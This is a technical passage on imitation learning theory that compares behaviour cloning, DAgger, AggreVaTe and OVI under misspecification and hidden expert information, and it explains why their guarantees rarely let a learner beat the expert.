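Even a cleverer interactive method can't do better in general. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two policies and u = 1 in which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected gap of at least a constant times T/n. For stochastic experts, the gap usually shrinks only as 1/√n, and interaction doesn't improve that rate in general either.

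The experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow as runs became longer, with the total reward scaled to stay constant. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, which ensured realizability. In a third task, a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The gap grew with length in this task, as did a measure of how complex a network has to be to represent the expert.

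These results reopened the question of how interaction helps, because engineers often find that interactive methods work better. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite one explanation, that the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert, and propose another, that the expert's actions are noisy. They point out that on-policy distillation also does better when the student and teacher have the same architecture, and in that case the student's lack of capacity can't be the reason.

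Foster and colleagues give an example where interaction helps for a reason unrelated to the horizon. In a two-decision task, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, while the second can repair any mistake and is easy to learn. A cloning method has to learn the complicated pattern because it gets no labels for the situations that follow a mistake. DAgger can do badly at the first decision and still learn the repair from only a few runs. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that interaction may reduce how much of the expert the learner has to represent.

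### When the class lacks the expert

A student language model may have too few parameters to match its teacher, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. Theorists call it misspecification when the learner can't represent the expert's behavior. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to dunk a basketball but can't jump as high as a person. It could still score with a lay-up, but a lay-up differs from the demonstrated movements at most steps. A surrogate loss can therefore be higher for the lay-up than for a failed jump that copies the person closely.

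Cheng and Boots make the same point with the two-step task described earlier. Its policy class contains an optimal policy, yet the error term after three rounds is 55,800, the average squared error of the best single action for the states 10, 100 and 550. The term can be this large because it measures how well one policy fits the expert in states that other policies reached.

When Π does not contain the expert, cloning's error also depends on the horizon T. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measured error as the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the closest policy in Π is at a distance D from the expert, an algorithm should ideally return a policy at a distance of at most C·D, plus a statistical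 error that vanishes with more data. For log-loss cloning, C grows in proportion to T even if no policy in Π gives any action a tiny probability. If some policies do, C can be infinite.

Minimising log loss can favour a policy that departs from the expert in more runs. Suppose that a run has 100 steps and the expert is deterministic. Policy A copies the expert in 99 per cent of runs, but in the remaining 1 per cent it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.1. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98 at every step of every run. A's average log loss per run is 0.01 × 100 × ln 10, or about 2.3, and B's is 100 × ln(1/0.98), or about 2.0. Cloning would therefore choose B, even though B departs from the expert at some point in 87 per cent of runs, compared with about 1 per cent for A. This happens because log loss penalises A at all 100 steps of a bad run, while the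 departure rate counts that run once.

The recorded runs contain enough information to keep C constant as T grows. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics that compares whole runs and caps the penalty for each. But it has to search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for neural networks. Methods that sum a loss over separate steps can't achieve a C that grows more slowly than T, whichever loss they use. The misspecification term in the bound on extra cost grows with the square root of C, so at T = 100 it is about ten times what it would be with a constant C.

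This limit applies even to learners that know the expert's policy exactly, if they choose their own policy one step at a time. It therefore covers some interactive methods, including Forward, a forerunner of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. But the proof uses a problem in which the misspecification is only 2^{−T}, so it gives little indication of how much performance suffers in ordinary tasks. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved, for a simplified family of language models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, that C must grow with T for every efficient algorithm.

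Better access to the expert doesn't remove the difficulty either. Drawing on a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe problems with T two-way decisions in which the learner's class of M policies doesn't include the expert. Finding a nearly optimal policy there requires on the order of M queries to the expert or to a simulator, even if the expert answers with its exact cost-to-go. M can be as large as 2^T, which is about a billion for T = 30.

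Some further assumption is therefore necessary. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose one about how much the learner can improve its policy, starting from the expert's states. They compare the best improvement available within the policy class Π with the best available if the learner could choose any action. The difference, ε_Π, is small if Π always contains a good response, whether or not it is the expert's.

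Their algorithm, GUITAR, doesn't query the expert. It learns a cost function that distinguishes the expert's runs from the learner's, then improves the policy against that function in a simulator, starting from recorded states. Misspecification adds at most Tε_Π to the cost, a bound that is linear in the horizon T. They also recommend starting some of the practice from states that a weaker but feasible policy visited, because a robot that can't reach the rim, for example, gains nothing from practising the end of a dunk.

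### Representing costs instead of actions

An expert's actions can be harder to represent than their consequences. Suppose a driver passes 1,000 junctions where the left and right roads are equally good, and takes one or the other out of habit. There are 2^1000 possible habits, and a policy class that is sure to contain the driver's policy has to include all of them. The cost-to-go can be the same function for every habit, because the choice of road doesn't affect the cost.

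Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that a learner can exploit this if it can query the expert in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class 𝒬 of candidate cost-to-go functions that contains Q_E. It observes only the expert's actions, not the costs or the values of Q_E.

The idea comes from the performance difference lemma, in which Q_E sets the price of each of the learner's actions. The learner doesn't know which function in 𝒬 is Q_E. But if its policy does nearly as well as the expert's actions according to every function in 𝒬, it also does nearly as well according to Q_E. OVI looks for such a policy one time step at a time. For step t it proceeds as follows:

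1. The learner runs the policies it has already settled for steps 1 to t − 1 and records the states it reaches at step t.
2. The expert gives an action for each of these states.
3. The learner starts with a policy that chooses all actions equally often.
4. It finds the function Q in 𝒬 that makes this policy look worst in comparison with the expert's actions.
5. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^{−ηQ(s,a)}, where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Actions that are costly according to Q become rarer.
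6. It repeats items 4 and 5 many times, averages the resulting policies, and moves on to step t + 1.

Item 5 is a no-regret update, so the averaged policy does well against all the functions that item 4 can produce. The learner works through the time steps in order, so the states at step t depend only on policies it has already fixed and don't shift while it adjusts the current one.

To guarantee a gap of at most Δ, OVI needs a number of expert queries of the order of

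T⁵R⁴ · log(A) · log(|𝒬|/δ) / Δ⁴,

up to further logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. The other factors are steep: halving Δ takes 16 times as many queries, and at T = 100 the factor T⁵ alone is 10 billion. A variant that reuses the expert's answers lowers the number of queries to the order of T³R² · log(|𝒬|/δ)/Δ², though it still needs as many runs of the learner as before. Like DAgger's, the guarantee is relative to the expert's cost. OVI relaxes what the learner has to represent and leaves the comparator where it was.

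Recorded demonstrations are not enough for this in general. Viano and colleagues constructed a family of two-step tasks in which 𝒬 contains only two functions, yet every method that learns from demonstrations alone needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states. They also give a pair of three-state tasks in which a large group of these methods, those that derive their policy from the functions in 𝒬, can fail by at least 1/4 however many demonstrations they have. In terms of the junctions, a learner that regards both roads as equally good will sometimes take the one the expert never takes. At the end of that road the two functions may rank different actions highest, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right, though it could find out by asking the expert once there.

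Viano and colleagues summarise which assumptions allow efficient learning in general, meaning that the number of runs grows only polynomially with T and with the logarithm of the class size:

| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Expert queries on the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of each single step | No | No |
| The expert's cost-to-go | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (behaviour cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

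Despite the "no" for demonstrations in the middle row, an optimal expert's demonstrations can suffice if the expert's own runs cover the relevant states well enough. Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to meet.

The OVI experiments used four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units each. Methods without interaction received 10 expert runs, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels on their own runs. With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, which also learns cost-to-go functions but works from demonstrations only, generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

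The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. The experiment uses network width as a proxy for the ability to represent the expert, and it doesn't establish that a network with 2 units can represent Q_E. The tested version also used a single policy for all time steps, whereas the theorem assumes a separate one for each. It is still unknown whether the method would help small language models learn from large ones.

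### When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

A learner stands in front of two closed doors. Opening the wrong one incurs a loss of 1, and looking behind them first incurs a loss of 0.1. The right door changes at random from run to run. The expert always knows which door is right, so it never looks and incurs no loss.

The doors look identical to the learner. Half of its labels are "left", half are "right", and none is "look". If it trains with the log loss, it learns to open each door half the time. If it trains with the 0-1 loss, it may learn to always open the same door. Either way, its average task loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a learner that looks first.

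The learner disagrees with the expert every time it looks and half the time it opens a door, so the surrogate loss is highest for looking, which is the best available policy. The expected number of disagreements per run, Tε_N, is 0.5, and u is 1. DAgger's bound therefore allows an extra cost of 0.5, and the learner incurs all of it. More data or a larger network would make no difference. Interaction doesn't help either, because the expert names a door whenever the learner asks what to do in front of the closed doors. OVI's assumption also fails, because the cost-to-go of opening the left door is 0 in some runs and 1 in others, although the learner's input is the same.

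Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They proved that a sufficiently flexible learner trained with the log loss ends up with an average of the expert's behaviour over all the states it can't tell apart:

π(a|o) = E[ π_E(a|s) | o ],

where o is what the learner observes in state s. With two doors this average is an even split.

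In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends N cells in each direction, with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The learner sees only one cell ahead. Until it sees an end of the corridor, half of its labels point left and half point right, so it wanders at random. For N = 10, the wandering takes 81 steps on average and the rest of the journey another 10, for a total of 91. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take 19 steps on average, and the expert needs 10.

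Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version in which they varied how far the expert and the learner could see. Cloning produced nearly optimal learners when both could see equally far, but much worse ones when the expert could see even slightly further. The largest differences in how far they could see were not always the most harmful.

The learner does better if its own experience gradually reveals what the expert knows. Suppose there are ten pairs of doors in a row, the right door is on the same side each time, and the learner finds out after each choice whether it was correct. In the demonstrations, the expert's previous action always predicts the next one, so a cloned policy may repeat whatever it did last. If its first guess is wrong, it then opens ten wrong doors, for an average loss of 5. An interactive learner also gets labels in the states that follow a wrong door, where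 the expert chooses the other side. It learns to switch, so only its first guess can be wrong, and its average loss is 0.5. This is still five times the loss from looking before the first choice, an action the expert never demonstrates.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) that methods that train on the learner's own runs handle problems of this kind better, because they learn to recover from poor early actions. Methods that train only on the expert's runs treat the learner's past actions as if the expert had chosen them. As a result, the learner often keeps repeating its own actions, which Swamy and colleagues call latching.

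Learning to look requires information that the expert's labels don't contain. Weihs and colleagues show this with a harder task, Poisoned Doors, in which a safe door opens only with a fixed code. In the four-door version, with rewards converted to costs, the safe door has a cost of 1, one of the other three has a cost of 0, and the remaining two have a cost of 4 each. The expert knows which door has a cost of 0 and opens it. A learner that imitates the expert chooses at random among the three other doors, for an average cost of about 2.7, while the best policy without the expert's knowledge enters the code, for a cost of 1.

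ADVISOR combines imitation with reinforcement learning on the task's own rewards. It trains a second policy purely by imitation and measures that policy's distance d from the expert's in each state. Where d is small, the learner can evidently copy the expert, so imitation gets most of the weight. As d grows, the weight on imitation falls as e^{−αd}, where α is a constant, and the rewards get more. On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR had a cost of 1. The best of a group of pure imitation methods that included behaviour cloning and DAgger had a cost of 2.59. Reinforcement learning alone had a cost of 2, because an untrained learner is very unlikely to find the code by chance.

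Elf Distillation, the method in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, 2023), also uses rewards from the environment when imitation alone isn't enough. Both methods depend on feedback about how well the learner's own actions turn out, which DAgger never receives.

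## AggreVaTe and the expert's cost-to-go

DAgger's data record what the expert would do but not the cost of each action, so all disagreements with the expert count equally. Ross and Bagnell noticed that, as a result, a learner that finds a cliffside road difficult can agree with the expert more often by driving off the cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate.

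Suppose a run has 100 decisions and the learner must choose between two policies. The first stays on the road but steers slightly differently from the expert in 10 of the 100 states it visits. The second drives off the cliff at the first decision and then holds the wheel straight, as the expert would. Their surrogate losses on their own states are 0.10 and 0.01, so the second policy is better by DAgger's standard, although its task cost is 100 and the first policy's is 0. This is consistent with DAgger's theorem, because the recoverability constant u is 100 beside a cliff, which makes uTε equal to 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100.

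Ross and Bagnell's remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). It keeps DAgger's loop of acting, consulting the expert and retraining, but trains on the expert's cost-to-go, Q_E, instead of the expert's actions.

### How the algorithm works

Each run produces one record:

1. The algorithm picks a time t at random between 1 and T.
2. The learner's current policy makes the first t − 1 decisions and reaches a state s.
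3. At step t the learner tries an action a, which may be random.
4. The expert makes all the remaining decisions, from step t + 1 to T.
5. The algorithm adds up the costs from step t to the end of the run. The total, Q̂, is an estimate of Q_E(s,a), and the record (s, t, a, Q̂) joins the dataset.

After m such runs, the algorithm fits a new policy to all the records so far and starts the next round. In the first round, the expert also makes the decisions before step t. In later rounds, the expert may make some of them with probability β_i, as in DAgger.

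In the earlier example of steering right with 20 steps left, AggreVaTe would record a cost of 3 beside a grass verge and 20 beside a cliff. DAgger would store the same label, "straight on", in both cases.

Fitting a policy to such records is called cost-sensitive classification, because the penalty for choosing an action is that action's cost. Each run reveals the cost of only one action, so the learner cannot directly search for the policy with the lowest total cost over the dataset. Ross and Bagnell's simplest solution is regression. The learner fits a function that predicts Q̂ from the state, time and action by minimising the squared error, and its policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. The fit can combine records of different actions in similar states, and it averages out some of the chance variation between runs.

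### The guarantee

The loss of a policy π in round i is the expected cost-to-go of its actions in the states collected in that round:

ℓ_i(π) = E_{t, s∼d_{μ_i}^t} [ Q_E(s,π) ],

where t is uniformly random and μ_i is the policy that collected the states. With unlimited data in each round, Ross and Bagnell proved that the best policy π̂ of the N rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O( Q_max T log T / (αN) ).

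The last term accounts for the rounds in which the expert makes some of the early decisions. Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go, and α sets how quickly the expert's share falls, since β_i is at most (1 − α)^{i−1}. If the expert helps only in round 1, this term is at most 2TQ_max/N. For T = Q_max = 100, that bound is 20,000/N, which approaches zero as N grows but stays above 1 until N reaches 20,000.

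The other two error terms are

ε_class = min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} E_{t, s∼d_{μ_i}^t} [ Q_E(s,π) − min_a Q_E(s,a) ],

ε_regret = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} ℓ_i(π_i) − min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} ℓ_i(π).

ε_regret is the average regret familiar from DAgger, now with cost-to-go as the loss, and a no-regret algorithm drives it to zero. ε_class measures how much more the actions of the best policy in Π cost than the cheapest action in each state. It can't be negative under this definition, although Cheng and Boots use a version that compares the policy with the expert's own action and can be.

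The proof is again short if the expert never acts before step t. By the performance difference lemma, J(π_i) − J(π_E) is T times the average of Q_E(s,π_i) − V_E(s) over the states that π_i visits, which are the states in round i's data. Averaged over the rounds, Q_E(s,π_i) exceeds the loss of the best single policy by exactly ε_regret. Since V_E(s) ≥ min_a Q_E(s,a), replacing V_E(s) with the minimum can only make the bound larger. The average gap is therefore at most T(ε_class + ε_regret), and at least one policy does no worse than the average.

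The constant u has disappeared because the loss already measures how much each mistake adds to the cost-to-go. The policy that drives off the cliff now incurs a loss of 100 at its first decision and nothing above the minimum afterwards, since every action has the same cost-to-go once the car is in mid-air. The policy that steers slightly differently but stays on the road incurs no loss, so AggreVaTe ranks it higher.

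Predicting the costs by regression adds a further loss. If no prediction in a state is off by more than e, the chosen action can cost at most 2e more than the cheapest, which happens when the learner underestimates one by e and overestimates the other by e. With A actions, the largest error is at most √A times the root-mean-square error over the actions. Over a whole run, the extra cost is then at most

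2√A · T · √ε_sq,

where ε_sq is the mean squared error in predicting Q_E. For three actions and T = 100, keeping this below 1 requires a typical error of about 0.003, on costs that can be as high as 100. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, the part of the extra cost that comes from limited data also shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as many. They note that other ways of training a cost-sensitive classifier avoid the square root.

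### Error and regret

Ross and Bagnell describe their result as a regret reduction and DAgger's as a weaker error reduction. DAgger's ε_N is an error because it includes every disagreement with the expert, even those no learner could avoid, whereas AggreVaTe's ε_class includes only the cost above that of the best action.

For example, a driver passes 20 junctions in a run of 100 decisions and tosses a coin at each, because both roads are equally good. Any learner will disagree with the driver at half the junctions, so ε_N is at least 0.1 even if the learner copies everything else perfectly. With u = 3, DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 3 × 100 × 0.1 = 30. But both roads have the same cost-to-go, so ε_class is zero and AggreVaTe's bound allows no extra cost once training is complete.

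The word "regret" has two meanings here, as Ross and Bagnell acknowledge. ε_regret is regret in the sense used for DAgger. More training removes it, but not ε_class, which compares the best single policy in Π with the best action in every state, even if no policy in Π could choose all those actions.

### What the data cost

DAgger can collect a label in every state the learner visits, so a run of T steps yields T examples, while AggreVaTe gets only one example per run. In the 2011 racing game, a lap produced about 1,000 labelled images for DAgger, but it would have produced a single number for AggreVaTe. The expert also has to make many decisions to produce that number. With T = 100 and a random t, it makes about 50 per run on average, and only their total cost is recorded.

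Choosing the action to try at random adds to the work of training because the action is often plainly bad. On a real mountain road, it may be too dangerous to test at all. Ross and Bagnell suggest borrowing from research on contextual bandits, where the problem is to choose among options when only the chosen option's outcome is visible.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a count for an easier setting, in which an oracle states the exact Q_E of any action on request. The learner keeps a weight for every policy in a finite class that contains the expert. In each round it visits one random time step of one run, asks for the costs of all A actions there, and shifts weight towards the policies that chose cheap ones. If the total cost of a run is at most 1, a gap of at most Δ takes on the order of

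T² · log(|Π|/δ) / Δ²

runs, and A times as many questions to the oracle. For T = 100, a million policies, δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 18 million runs, leaving out constants. The factor T² arises because the guarantee multiplies the average error per step by T, so that average has to be very accurate. As with DAgger, such figures describe the worst case.

Unlike DAgger, AggreVaTe also needs a way to measure the task's cost. A passenger can say how they would have steered even if they cannot estimate the cost of the rest of the journey. Viano and colleagues therefore class AggreVaTe as a method with "value feedback", and note that it is unclear how a learner could directly estimate these values without observing the costs.

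The effort required of the expert matters less when the expert is a computer program. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) mentions experts that are too slow to use after training or that rely on information available only during training. When a parser is being trained, for instance, the correct parse is known, so a program can often quickly work out how good a parse is still possible from a partial one.

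*Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017) uses such an expert to teach a program to search for paths on a map. The learner sees only the part of the map it has explored and must decide which point to explore next. The expert sees the whole map, so one run of a standard shortest-path algorithm backwards from the goal gives it the cost-to-go from every point. In all eight kinds of map, the method needed fewer exploration steps than a learner trained only on the expert's searches, though in one the difference was negligible. In a simulated canyon, it explored 18 points to find a route for a helicopter, while a greedy search explored 142 and A*, a classical search algorithm, explored 2,531.

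As a compromise for other tasks, Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and then refining it with a smaller number of AggreVaTe's resource-intensive runs.

### When the learner has to carry on alone

Q_E assumes that the expert takes over after the tried action. This is true during training, but afterwards the learner has to make the next decision too. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) calls AggreVaTe a one-step greedy algorithm because it optimises only the next action and uses the expert's cost-to-go to account for the rest. Looking one step ahead is enough if the expert is optimal and the learner can act as well as the expert from then on, but it can fail badly if the learner can't.

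Ross and Bagnell give an example with two roads to the same destination. The short road is narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the long road is safe. The expert takes the short road. No policy in the learner's class can drive it without falling off, but some can drive the long road safely.

Suppose the short road costs 10 when the expert drives, but a learner who takes it falls off and incurs a total cost of 80. The long road costs 20 with any competent driver. At the junction, AggreVaTe tries both turns and has the expert finish each run, so it records a cost of 10 for the short road and 20 for the long one. The learner therefore takes the short road and incurs a cost of 80.

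The performance difference lemma still holds. It attributes the whole gap of 70 between learner and expert to steering errors on the narrow road. The turn adds nothing to the gap, since the expert makes the same one. Yet the turn is the only decision the learner could have improved, because every policy in its class makes those steering errors. On the collected data, a policy that chooses the long road looks worse by 10, because its cost is 10 higher at the junction and it would steer just as badly as earlier policies did in the narrow-road states they reached. The learner thus has no regret, Tε_class is 70, and the theorem's bound equals the learner's actual cost of 80.

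A lower bound in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* has the same structure, but with an enormous number of roads. The learner passes a series of two-way junctions and ends up in one of many places. In one of them, a policy in the learner's class can finish the task at no cost. In nearly all the others, the task ends with a random question from a huge list whose answers follow no pattern. The expert has memorised every answer, so it can finish at no cost from anywhere, and its cost-to-go is zero for both turns at every junction. These values are exact, but they give no information about which route the learner could complete. Finding a good policy takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the policy class.

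Ross and Bagnell also propose a reversed procedure, in which the expert drives until the random time and the learner finishes the run. The costs recorded at the junction would then be 80 for the short road and 20 for the long one, if the learner can already drive the long one. But this method trains the learner on the states the expert visits, and the expert never takes the long road. The guarantee weakens the more those states differ from the ones a good policy in the class would visit.

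### Waiting in front of the doors

The learner may also do worse than the expert because it has less information. In the two-door example, where opening the wrong door costs 1 and looking first costs 0.1, DAgger's learner opens a door at random, at an average cost of 0.5. AggreVaTe does better because it tries actions that the expert never takes, such as looking. It records an average cost of 0.5 for opening a random door and 0.1 for looking and then letting the expert open the right door, so its learner looks first, at a cost of 0.1.

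This success depends on there being no cheap way to put off the decision. Suppose that the learner has T = 5 decisions, must open a door by the fifth, and can wait at a cost of 0.05 each time. Waiting reveals nothing. But if the learner waits and the expert then takes over, the expert opens the right door, so the recorded cost of waiting is 0.05. Looking still has a recorded cost of 0.1. The same comparison holds at each of the first four decisions, so the learner waits four times. At the fifth it has to guess. Its expected cost is

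4 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.7,

which is seven times the cost of looking and more than DAgger's learner pays for guessing immediately.

The performance difference lemma gives the same figure. The expert's cost is zero, and so is V_E in every state the learner reaches. The extra cost of the learner's action, Q_E − V_E, is 0.05 at each of the first four decisions and 0.5 at the fifth, for a total of 0.7. For a learner that looks first, the extra cost is 0.1 for looking and 0 for opening the right door, or 0.1 in total. The lemma therefore ranks the two policies correctly when the extra costs are summed over the states each policy itself visits.

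AggreVaTe compares policies on the states it has collected. A learner that waits doesn't know the right door at any of its five decisions. On those states, a policy that looks whenever it doesn't know the right door would incur a cost of 0.1 at each of the first four decisions and 0.5 at the last, for a total of 0.9. Waiting has a total cost of 0.7, so it is the best policy in hindsight, and the learner again has no regret. Starting with a learner that already looks doesn't help either. Waiting would still have the lower recorded cost at the first decision, so retraining would replace looking with waiting.

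*Data-driven Planning* explains this behaviour for any expert that sees more than the learner. Training on such an expert's costs is equivalent to training on their average over all the states that fit what the learner has observed:

E[ Q_E(s,a) | o ],

where o stands for the learner's observations so far. Planning researchers know this rule as QMDP. It assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, which is true if a fully informed expert takes over. A learner that follows the rule has no reason to pay for information it expects to receive for free.

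The paper illustrates the problem with a robot that has to leave a dark room. The robot can't see the door, but it can switch on the light. The expert knows where the door is and always walks straight to it, so the robot learns to search in the dark. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that such methods work well when actions that are useful anyway also provide the necessary information. This is true of path search, where exploring a promising point both extends the path and reveals more of the map. For tasks like the dark room, *Data-driven Planning* suggests rewarding the expert during training for reducing uncertainty.

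A similar problem has appeared in models that answer questions about images, although these are trained to match a teacher's token probabilities, without using costs-to-go. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied students whose teacher saw an enlarged view of the relevant part of each image. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while four such students used it on 7 to 59 per cent. When Dai and colleagues rewarded a student directly for zooming in on the region the teacher had seen, it used the tool on 87 per cent of questions.

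## Why the guarantees stop at the expert, and the one step by which they can pass it

Descriptions of imitation learning often suggest that a learner can at best equal its expert. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), researchers do not in general intend the learner to outperform the expert. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives a reason: most methods either copy the demonstrator directly or look for a reward function that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* states the limit more exactly, saying that DAgger and AggreVaTe guarantee either the expert's performance or one step of improvement on it.

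No better proof could guarantee that DAgger outperforms the expert. AggreVaTe can outperform the expert, but its guarantee stops there because of how Ross and Bagnell stated their theorem in 2014.

### What the labels leave open

DAgger's bound, J(π_E) + uTε_N, can't fall below the expert's cost, because ε_N is never negative. This is partly due to the proof, which counts every departure from the expert as adding u to the cost, even when the learner chooses a lower-cost action and its term Q_E − V_E in the performance difference lemma is negative. A more careful analysis might take these negative terms into account.

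It can't, because the labels are the same whatever the task cost is. Ross and colleagues set out to bound J(π) for any cost function between 0 and 1, using only how closely π mimics the expert. One such function, C_0, charges 1 for each action that differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. Under C_0, a deterministic expert has a total cost of 0. Now suppose that some method sees only states and labels, and guarantees

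J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) − g

for every cost function, with g greater than 0. Under C_0 this would mean J(π̂) ≤ −g, which is impossible because costs are never negative. No such method exists, however much data it collects and whichever states it asks about.

C_0 is a realistic cost function for some tasks. Ross and colleagues point out that the task cost and the surrogate loss are often the same, for instance when the aim is to predict an expert's actions. In their handwriting experiment, the label was the correct letter, so any other prediction was a mistake.

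Under C_0 the expert is perfect, though, and it may seem unfair to demand improvement where there is no room for any. But labels are also insufficient when there is room. Suppose a driver travels at 60 km/h on an empty road, and the learner can choose 50, 60 or 70. One cost function measures delay and assigns these speeds costs of 1, 0.5 and 0. Another measures fuel use and assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. The driver is suboptimal under both, and the label is "60" under both. If the learner chooses the speeds with probabilities p_50, p_60 and p_70, its expected costs are

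p_50 + 0.5 p_60 for delay, and 0.5 p_60 + p_70 for fuel.

A learner's costs under the two cost functions always add up to 1, as the driver's do, so a learner that does better than the driver under one does worse by the same amount under the other.

The learner needs some knowledge of the cost to break the tie. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class and look for a policy that does well under every function in it. If the class contained delay but not fuel use, the learner could safely speed up. The improvement would then come from what the designer knew about the task, since the labels would still be "60".

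The same reasoning applies to OVI, an algorithm by Viano and colleagues that uses a class 𝒬 of candidate cost-to-go functions. A gain over the expert could be guaranteed only where some other choice of action has a lower cost-to-go than the expert's under every function in 𝒬. Their theorem doesn't establish such gains.

Cheng and Boots express DAgger's limit by treating DAgger as AggreVaTe applied to a substitute task, in which the cost of an action is its distance from the expert's action. The expert is optimal in this task and V_E is zero everywhere, so no policy can do better than the expert at it, even if the expert performs the real task badly.

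### The line that discards the gain

AggreVaTe observes the real costs, so the argument about labels doesn't apply to it. But the bound Ross and Bagnell published for it also never falls below J(π_E), because of a single line in their proof.

If the expert never helps to choose the states, the proof first arrives at

J(π̄) − J(π_E) = T · min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} E_{t, s∼d_{π_i}^t} [ Q_E(s,π) − V_E(s) ] + Tε_regret,

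where J(π̄) is the average cost of the N policies. So far everything is exact. The next line replaces V_E(s) with min_a Q_E(s,a), which turns the first term on the right into Tε_class and the equality into an upper bound. The replacement allows Ross and Bagnell to compare the best policy in Π with an ideal classifier, as is standard in research on cost-sensitive classification.

Nothing is lost if the expert always chooses the cheapest action. But if the driver brakes too late before a bend, V_E(s) is higher than min_a Q_E(s,a), and the difference is the amount that one better action would save. The proof discards this saving at every state. Let Γ be its average over the states in the data:

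Γ = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} E_{t, s∼d_{π_i}^t} [ V_E(s) − min_a Q_E(s,a) ].

Putting it back restores the equality:

J(π̄) = J(π_E) − TΓ + T(ε_class + ε_regret).

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) keeps this term in its analysis, which uses rewards and allows for several experts. The effect of the term can be large. Suppose T = 100, a better action would lower the cost by 0.05 per step on average, ε_class is 0.02 and the regret has vanished. The average policy's total cost is then 5 − 2 = 3 lower than the expert's, while the 2014 bound guarantees only that it is at most 2 higher.

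The ε_class of Cheng and Boots measures the learner against the expert's own action. It equals Ross and Bagnell's ε_class minus Γ, so it can be negative, and in this example it is −0.03. A negative value means that some policy in Π is better than the expert on the states AggreVaTe collects. If Π contains the expert's policy, Cheng and Boots's ε_class can't be positive, because the expert scores zero on it.

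Sun and colleagues state a bound with an explicit term for the improvement. For a class that contains the expert, the best policy's cost is at most the expert's, minus a term for how much the best policy in hindsight beats the expert on the training states, plus an error that shrinks as ln N/N. None of these versions can be used to predict the size of the improvement, which depends on the expert's flaws and on whether the learner visits the states where those flaws matter.

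### One step of policy iteration

Policy iteration is a classical method for finding an optimal policy. It computes the cost-to-go of the current policy, switches to the action with the lowest cost-to-go in every state, and repeats with the new policy. Cheng and Boots describe AggreVaTe as approximately one step of policy iteration, starting from the expert policy.

The performance difference lemma shows why an exact step can't produce a policy worse than the expert. Let π_+ be the policy that always picks the action with the lowest Q_E. In every state, Q_E(s,π_+) is at most V_E(s), so no term in the lemma's sum is positive, and J(π_+) ≤ J(π_E). This holds from any starting state, so π_+ is at least as good as the expert everywhere, not just on average. It is strictly better if its runs ever reach a state where the expert's action doesn't have the lowest Q_E.

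The new policy can improve on the old one without picking the best action. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* that, when the values are exact, the new policy is an improvement whenever its actions are at least as good on average as the old policy's in every state, and better in some.

A step of policy iteration can change many decisions within one run. If a driver brakes late at 20 bends and each delay adds 1 to the cost, π_+ brakes on time at all of them and lowers the total cost by 20. The step is limited because it evaluates each action as if the driver would make all the later decisions, including braking late at the remaining bends.

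The guarantee for π_+ also assumes that the learner can represent π_+ and knows Q_E exactly. The first assumption fails in the earlier example, where only the expert can drive the narrow road between cliffs. The second fails when the learner has to estimate the costs. If each estimate can be off by e, the learner is certain to improve on the expert in a state only if the best action there has a cost more than 2e below that of the expert's action. Small flaws in an expert are therefore harder to remove than large ones, and trying to remove them can make the policy worse.

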